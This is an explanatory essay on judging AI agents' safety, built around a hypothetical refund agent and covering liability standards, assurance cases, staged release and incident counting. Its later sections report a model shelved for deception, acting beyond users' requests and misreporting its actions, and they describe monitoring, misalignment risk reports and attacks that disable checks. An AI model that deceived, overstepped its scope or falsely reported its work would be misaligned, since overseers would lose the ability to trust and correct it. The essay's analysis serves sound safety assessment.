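Many people would accept an AI system that causes no more harm than the people or machines it replaces. This rule is easy to explain, and it doesn't demand perfection from a new system when the old one was far from perfect. It works best when there are good records of how the old system performed. The staff cause 70,000 dollars of harm, so the strict agent passes with 40,000 and the flexible agent fails with 90,000.

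Both agents would pass if the shop compared only errors, because both cause less harm through errors than the staff do. The flexible agent fails because of attacks, a hazard that an assessor used to reviewing staff mistakes might overlook. Under HSE's guidance on transferred risk, if a safety measure creates a different hazard, the organisation must control that hazard too, and should drop the measure if the new risk would still exceed the risk it was meant to prevent.

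The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of harms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing the same task. If people do a share $w$ of the work, the benchmark is

$$w H_{\text{people}} + (1-w) H_{\text{AI}}.$$

Suppose staff and AI agents each handle half of all similar refunds. For the same number of requests, staff cause $70,000 of harm a year and other shops' agents cause $120,000. The benchmark is then the average, $95,000, and the flexible agent passes. If the other agents improve until they cause only $50,000, the benchmark falls to $60,000 and the flexible agent fails. Diamantis's standard therefore gets stricter as the technology improves, but if the other agents on the market are poor, another poor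 agent can count as reasonable.

A narrower comparison can also have side effects. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a rule from American agency law that requires human agents to take the care normal "in similar circumstances" and takes account of any special skills they have. Applied to AI, the rule would hold an agent built for refunds to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same job. Large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources, whose products could be less safe.

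### Cost against expected harm

On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had left the previous afternoon. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat if somebody had been aboard to discover the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, an American appeal court, had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame.

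Judge Learned Hand reviewed earlier cases and found no general rule about when an attendant may leave a barge. The owner's duty depended on the probability $P$ that the barge would break away, the size $L$ of the resulting loss, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. An owner who omitted a precaution was liable if

$$B < P L.$$

A storm or a crowded harbour raises $P$, so the owner must take more care. But Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the attendant's freedom counted as part of the burden. The court held only that, in those conditions, the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours unless there was an excuse for the absence.

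Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's test differs somewhat from the one modern economists use. Economists usually compare the cost of an extra precaution with the harm it would prevent, instead of with the whole expected loss. The two tests can give different answers. If the strict agent cost only $60,000 a year more than the flexible one, the extra cost would be less than the flexible agent's total harm of $90,000 but more than the $50,000 of harm the strict agent would prevent.

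Both versions let the shop choose the flexible agent at the actual extra cost of $100,000. HSE's approach led to the strict agent because it gives extra weight to safety and starts from the staff. Comparing costs with expected harm works best for frequent, moderate losses that insurers can price. It can also show when further spending on safety would do more good elsewhere.

For attacks, however, nobody has a good estimate of $P$. If attacks on the flexible agent cost customers more than 130,000 dollars a year instead of 80,000, the strict agent is the better choice. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that courts could use an AI system's own risk assessments as evidence of the missing probabilities and losses. These assessments would at least show what the developer could have known, though they may be wrong.

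Developers may also exaggerate the benefits they would lose by being careful. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that some will argue AI agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. It points out that the same developers' lawyers may say harm is impossible to predict. A court or regulator should demand equally strong evidence for forecasts of benefit and of harm. It should also ask who bears the loss, because the formula treats a dollar the shop saves as equal to a dollar stolen from a customer.

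### State of the art

Laws and standards often require protection in line with the "state of the art", which can mean either the best protection available or what most of the industry does. If most shops use flexible agents, the flexible agent meets the second definition but not the first, because the strict agent is on the market and causes less harm.

Courts and regulators have good reasons not to rely on common practice alone. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. HSE likewise warns that a practice used throughout an industry may not reduce risk enough.

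The best-available meaning is useful where technology changes quickly, because the requirement becomes stricter as technology improves, without a new law. It is less useful when even the best protection is poor. A company could install the leading filter against prompt injection and meet the state of the art, even though adaptive attackers beat such filters most of the time. The result also depends on which products the assessor counts as comparable, and on how much extra cost makes a product unavailable in practice.

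One remedy is to replace "all else being equal" with specific design requirements. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for AI agents. Developers would have to give users enough information to understand what an agent knows and intends to do, and keep tamper-evident records of its tool calls and people's approvals. An auditor can check whether such records exist. But the proposal requires only "proportionate" safeguards before risky steps, which leaves a narrower judgement about what counts as proportionate.

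### The case for vague norms

All five rules involve judgement, and some of their defenders see this as an advantage. Hand rejected a general rule for barges because the danger changed with the weather, the harbour and the hour. HSE defended "so far as is reasonably practicable" on similar grounds when the United Kingdom was accused of not properly implementing a European safety directive. It argued that the phrase makes the law flexible, whereas some other countries write absolute duties that their courts then soften. A legal maximum error rate for AI agents set in 2023 would probably now be too lax for some uses and still unattainable for others.

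A vague norm can also be harder to exploit. If a law allows 100 harmful errors a year, a company may stop improving once it gets down to 100. A duty to do what is reasonable has no such stopping point. Ross made a related point about moral theory when he wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more" than a neat system.

The main objection to a vague norm is that it often lets the assessed party choose the comparison. If two systems are compared on six independent features, and each system is equally likely to win on any feature, a given system has a 63 in 64 chance of winning on at least one. A seller can therefore nearly always find something to advertise, and can also choose the test conditions, the attacker's budget and the baseline. The same freedom exists wherever a law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, as the EU AI Act does.

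*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found this problem in one AI provider's safety policy, which it scored at 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The provider had promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, which the evaluation called vague and discretionary. It recommended stating the maximum risk the company would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, even though the science is still developing, because the company will operate with some tolerance for risk whether or not it writes one down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that new safety practices for the most capable AI systems often fit poorly with established risk management, or may even undermine it.

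The objection is stronger against vague norms applied in private than in court. A judge hears both sides, publishes reasons and can be overruled, so decisions gradually make the norm more precise. A company that judges its own product may face no challenge until somebody is harmed.

### Writing the comparison down first

The flexibility is worth keeping, but the assessed party should not be able to choose the comparison after seeing the results. The buyer or a regulator can write the comparison down before testing and revise it openly when circumstances change. For the shop's choice of agent, a precise version of the norm might read:

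1. Estimate each agent's yearly harm to customers from the shop's own mix of requests, and from attackers who know the agent's instructions and can make 200 attempts per scenario.
2. Reject any agent that lets one outsider obtain more than one other customer's record.
3. Among the remaining agents, choose the one with the lowest expected harm, unless it costs over three times as much extra as the harm it prevents compared with a cheaper agent.
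4. If the measurements cannot distinguish the agents' harm, choose the cheaper one.

If both agents keep to the limit on records, the shop should choose the strict one, because the extra 100,000 dollars is only twice the harm it prevents. The factor of three is still a judgement, but a reviewer can challenge it and see that any factor below two would reverse the choice.

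## Deciding on release and checking the decision in use

The strict agent came out better than the flexible one in the shop's written comparison, but it may still be too dangerous to use. To decide on release, the shop has to combine its test results, design limits and assumptions into an argument that someone else can check. It also has to keep checking after release, because customers, attackers and software all change.

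### An assurance case for the refund agent

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. The author starts from a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until there is direct evidence for each. The shop's top claim might be that version 1.4 of the strict agent is acceptable for refund requests in English from customers in one country, with the present payment tool and checking program. Two branches support it, here with invented results:

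| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | The agent attempts a bad action on at most 2 requests in 10,000 | No bad action in 15,000 requests sampled from recent use | The mix of requests stays the same |
| Errors | The check misses at most 1 bad action in 1,000 | It caught all 3,000 planted bad actions | Real mistakes are no harder to catch than planted ones |
| Errors | A refund never cancels other orders | The database rejects the agent's command to cancel | Nobody restores the permission |
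| Attacks | The agent can open only the logged-in customer's orders | Code review, and no other order opened in any test | The thief does not have other customers' passwords |
| Attacks | No refund exceeds 100 dollars or goes to a new card | A proof that covers any text the model could produce | There is no other route to the shop's bank account |
| Attacks | Skilled attackers gain little | 200 attempts in each of 50 scenarios led to two wrongful payments and no exposed records | Real attackers are no better than the testers |

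The first two claims together support the shop's limit of one serious exposure of customer data in ten years. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a component that misses its target, so the chance that at least one test does so could be close to 10%. The shop can therefore claim only about 90% confidence in the combined figure.

The case must also state the remaining risk. Even if every claim is true, the agent may expose somebody's data once in ten years, and a thief with many accounts could collect many wrongful refunds of up to 100 dollars each. A named person with the authority to refuse the release should accept those risks in writing.

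A common objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system released, and so look for evidence in its favour. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

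One remedy is to have the author list defeaters, which are claims that would undermine the argument if true. Salako and Muhammad describe an approach called Assurance 2.0 that requires this and expects authors to keep updating the case. For the checking program, one defeater would be that the testers planted only easy mistakes. The shop could then pay someone to look for evidence of this, preferably someone who gains nothing from the release.

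### Why the two branches stay separate

A manager may want one figure for the chance that something goes wrong. The error branch offers a rate, 0.1 exposures a year. The attack branch offers a limit on what each attacker can get, one other customer's record. To add them, the shop would need the number $N$ of outsiders who will reach that limit in a year:

$$\text{exposures per year} \le 0.1 + N .$$

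If $N$ is 0, the total is 0.1, and if $N$ is 5, it could be as high as 5.1. The total depends almost entirely on a guess about thieves, and more of them will come if they hear that the attack works. The shop used such a guess when it compared the two agents by adding up expected losses from errors and attacks. That can be good enough for ranking two agents if the shop also tries other guesses, but it is a poor basis for release, because a low guess would let almost any agent pass. The shop should release the agent only if both branches hold.

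The branches still affect each other because a security weakness can invalidate the argument about errors. Suppose the testers find that an outsider can switch off the checking program. The agent attempts an average of 0.27 bad actions a day across 1,370 requests, and without the check every bad action would reach customers. One day without the check would therefore use up almost three years' allowance of exposures. The results of the 15,000 clean tests would still be accurate, but the multiplication that relied on the check would no longer apply. The argument would also fail if an attacker could alter the agent's instructions, because the shop would then be running an agent it had never tested. Khlaaf calls assessments that account for such threats "security-informed safety".

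A protection can also fail without an attacker. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that a classifier (a filter for dangerous material) had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic did not notice at the time. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic worsened its earlier rating of one risk, which involved known chemical and biological weapons. An assurance case that relies on a filter therefore needs continuing evidence that the filter is running.

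### A low risk for a reason that may not last

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much larger argument of this kind. Its section on the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe rests on eight claims. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic rates the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

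Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

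So a conclusion can be right even when much of the argument for it is weak. Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm, and the shop relies on something similar when it caps refunds at 100 dollars. But the shop controls its cap, whereas a developer's next model will probably be more capable, which weakens the protection even if nobody intends that. The developer then needs either stronger evidence about alignment and safeguards or tests that show the models are still too limited to do serious harm. Such tests can stop being informative as models improve. According to the blog post about the report, Anthropic's best task-based tests for another risk, automated research, had saturated, which means that models score so well that the tests can no longer reveal a limit.

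In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a developer sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious harm. The threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model reaches it. A developer should decide in advance what to do if the evidence is unclear, and the cautious choice is to treat the threshold as crossed.

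What an outside review can tell the public depends on the terms of access. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw far more private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

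In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a more basic problem, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims partly address this complaint, since a critic can identify which ones the conclusion depends on most. But several use terms such as "somewhat unlikely", which no count of incidents could contradict.

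### A model that missed its threshold

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

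False reporting is especially serious because it weakens other evidence. If the refund agent tells staff it has refunded a customer when it has not, monitoring that relies on the agent's reports will miss the failure. The shop should therefore take its figures from the records of the payment and email tools.

OpenAI's decision shows that an internal threshold can stop a release, even at a late stage and at a commercial cost. But outsiders cannot easily evaluate a threshold that a company sets and applies itself unless the company publishes both the limit and the score. Comparing a new model with its predecessor also has a weakness, familiar from the rules for tolerable risk, because the new model can improve on a poor one and still be unsafe.

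After a failed test, a developer may try again with a new version. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In general, if a bad version has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of five bad versions passes is $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. Training a model on cases similar to the ones it failed can make a pass even less informative, so a version that follows a failure should face fresh tests.

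Using a model inside the company carries risk even if the model is never released. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe whether a model stays in the company or goes to users. In its risk report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment less likely when customers use its models than when the company uses them itself. A developer therefore needs to decide on internal use before it decides on release, and needs separate evidence for that decision.

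### Releasing in stages

The shop could also release the system for limited use at first. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and restricting irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which an operator expands use as evidence of safe operation accumulates, so that little is at stake while the operator knows least about the system.

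For example, the refund agent could handle about 2,080 requests in the first month, or 5% of the total, while staff read every email before it goes out. At two minutes per email, this would take about 70 hours. By the rule of three, a month without a bad action would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 700, which is about seven times the target of 2 in 10,000. The first stage cannot confirm that the agent meets the target, but it can reveal a large difference between the test requests and real ones while staff can still catch the consequences.

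### Counting incidents against exposure

After release, the shop should divide the number of failures by exposure, which is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. Suppose the check blocks 8 bad actions in November and 14 in December, while requests rise from 40,000 to 70,000 because of Christmas. The rate is 2 in 10,000 in both months. Pan and colleagues suggest miles, hours of work or tool calls as measures of exposure for other systems. They use published stories about AI incidents only to study causes, because such stories rarely include exposure data.

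An incident rate can change enormously depending on which measure of exposure the incidents are divided by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search behind its three disclosed intrusions had missed some transcripts with internet access, and that these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Dividing four incidents by 481 million gives about one in 120 million, but that rate greatly understates the risk because the wider search included many kinds of transcript in which a model may have had no way to reach the internet. A fairer denominator is the number of runs in which a model could have reached it. The fourth case also shows that a count may be low because the search was limited.

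Serious exposures of customer data are too rare for the shop to monitor directly. If the rate rose fivefold, to one every two years, the shop would wait two years on average for the first. It can instead count the bad actions that the check blocks. An agent that just meets its target attempts about 8 a month. If these are independent, an alarm set at 16 a month would go off by chance in only about 1% of months. If the agent's failure rate doubled, the alarm would have a 60% chance of going off in the first month and an 84% chance within two.

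This count can mislead because if the check deteriorates, it blocks fewer bad actions and the agent seems to have improved. The shop should plant some bad actions every month to confirm that the check still catches them, and have staff review what it blocked. As Salako and Muhammad explain, an intervention removes the evidence of what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that the braking was necessary. The shop's task is easier than a car maker's, because staff can open a blocked email and see where it would have gone.

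### What 479 disengagements show

Test records from self-driving cars show how easily a trend can mislead. Companies testing such cars in California must report disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode, for instance because the safety driver takes over. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 of them from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company $m$ and month $t$, they modelled the number of disengagements as

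$$N_{mt} \sim \text{Poisson}\left(x_{mt}\, e^{\alpha_m + \beta_m t}\right),$$

where $x_{mt}$ is the number of miles driven. A negative $\beta_m$ means that disengagements per mile are falling.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
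| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove by far the most miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times as high.

Waymo's rate also seemed to be falling. Its estimated slope was −0.021, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.011. The slope was 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally require. But a Poisson model assumes that events occur independently, and Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance around their expected values that such a model predicts. Disengagements may have clustered, with several in the same month sharing a cause. Changes in the fleet or its routes could also have increased the variance.

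To allow for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by $\sqrt{2.03}$, which raised it to 0.016. The slope was then 1.3 standard errors below zero, so Waymo's improvement was no longer distinguishable from no change. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI were still distinguishable from no change after the same correction.

Waymo's cars may still have been improving, since the corrected interval for the change in the rate over two years runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude only that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. The same caution applies to the refund agent, because one badly designed receipt from a popular supplier could cause a dozen failures in a week.

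Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a cautious driver may take over unnecessarily and a car may do something hazardous without anyone taking over. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against combining disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe.

### A good average and an unacceptable failure

Waymo now runs a large commercial service without safety drivers. The company's own analyses have found that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

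On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo also issued safety recalls in 2026.

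The good average and the freeway failure are both real. The failure does not affect the injury rate because nobody was injured, and the cars encounter freeway closures too rarely to change the average much anyway. The average also covers only outcomes common enough to measure. According to the road safety agency NHTSA, there are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so precisely comparing the cars' death rate with that of human drivers would take many hundreds of millions of miles.

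The ban may cost lives, since people who cannot take a Waymo on the freeway may ride with a more dangerous human driver. That would be a strong argument against stopping the whole service, but it is weaker against a ban limited to the conditions in which the cars failed. Any car in the fleet may repeat a fault in the shared software at the next closure, and workers on a closed road have little protection. Closures also make up very little of the cars' driving, so a low overall injury rate cannot show that the cars are safer than human drivers there.

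### When to test again and whom to tell

The shop should decide before release which events will trigger new tests or a shutdown, because afterwards it will have customers waiting and a reason to explain bad news away. Pan and colleagues recommend responses that grow with the severity of the risk, from more logging to isolating the system. The shop's plan might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
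| A new model, tool, policy or set of instructions | Retest whatever the change affects before using it |
| Blurred receipts rise from 1% to 3% of requests | Recalculate the failure rate and test more blurred receipts |
| The check blocks 16 or more bad actions in a month | Have staff confirm every email until they find the cause |
| The check misses a planted bad action | Stop automatic emails and retest the check |
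| A customer's data reaches a stranger | Stop emails and investigate, even if the yearly rate is still within the limit |
| Somebody publishes an attack that works on the same model | Try it on the agent that day |
| A year passes without any of these | Review the whole assurance case |

Errors and attacks need separate reporting routes. An error report should go to the people who run and repair the agent, and they can share it widely, since other staff may have seen the same mistake. An attack report should go to a small security team, because the message that worked could help other attackers and the team may need to preserve evidence or warn the model's supplier. The error team divides failures by requests. The security team records the worst thing an attacker achieved and how long it took anyone to notice, since a fall in attacks per request may only mean that attackers have moved to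 other targets.

A customer who receives a stranger's receipt cannot know whether an error or an attack caused it, so the shop needs a single place for complaints. Whoever sorts them can ask whether an outsider could have chosen the input, and can send doubtful cases to both teams. Legal duties may not depend on the cause. For example, under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the authorities about a breach of personal data, whether it was an accident or an attack.

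### Signs of a weak assessment

Each of the following signs raises a question that the developer should be able to answer, though none proves that a system is dangerous.

1. The main claim names no version and no operating conditions, so no change could ever make it out of date.
2. A failure rate comes without a unit or a definition of failure.
3. The developer reports that testers found no failures, but not how many tests they ran.
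4. An attack success rate comes without the number of attempts or what the attackers knew.
5. A single score combines errors with attacks, or frequent small harms with rare disasters.
6. The author multiplies the failure rates of two components without evidence that they fail independently.
7. The risk is "low" or "acceptable", but nobody has said what finding would change the rating.
8. The system is harmless only because it can do little, and nobody is testing whether that is still true.
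9. The developer chose the threshold after seeing the results, or retested new versions on the same cases until one passed.
10. Incident counts come without exposure, or from a search that covered only the obvious places.
11. The evidence about what the system did comes from the system's own account.
12. The developer could veto or redact the outside review, and readers cannot tell what it removed.
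13. The latest change to the model, its tools or its instructions is more recent than the latest test.
14. Nobody outside the team that built the system has the authority to stop it.
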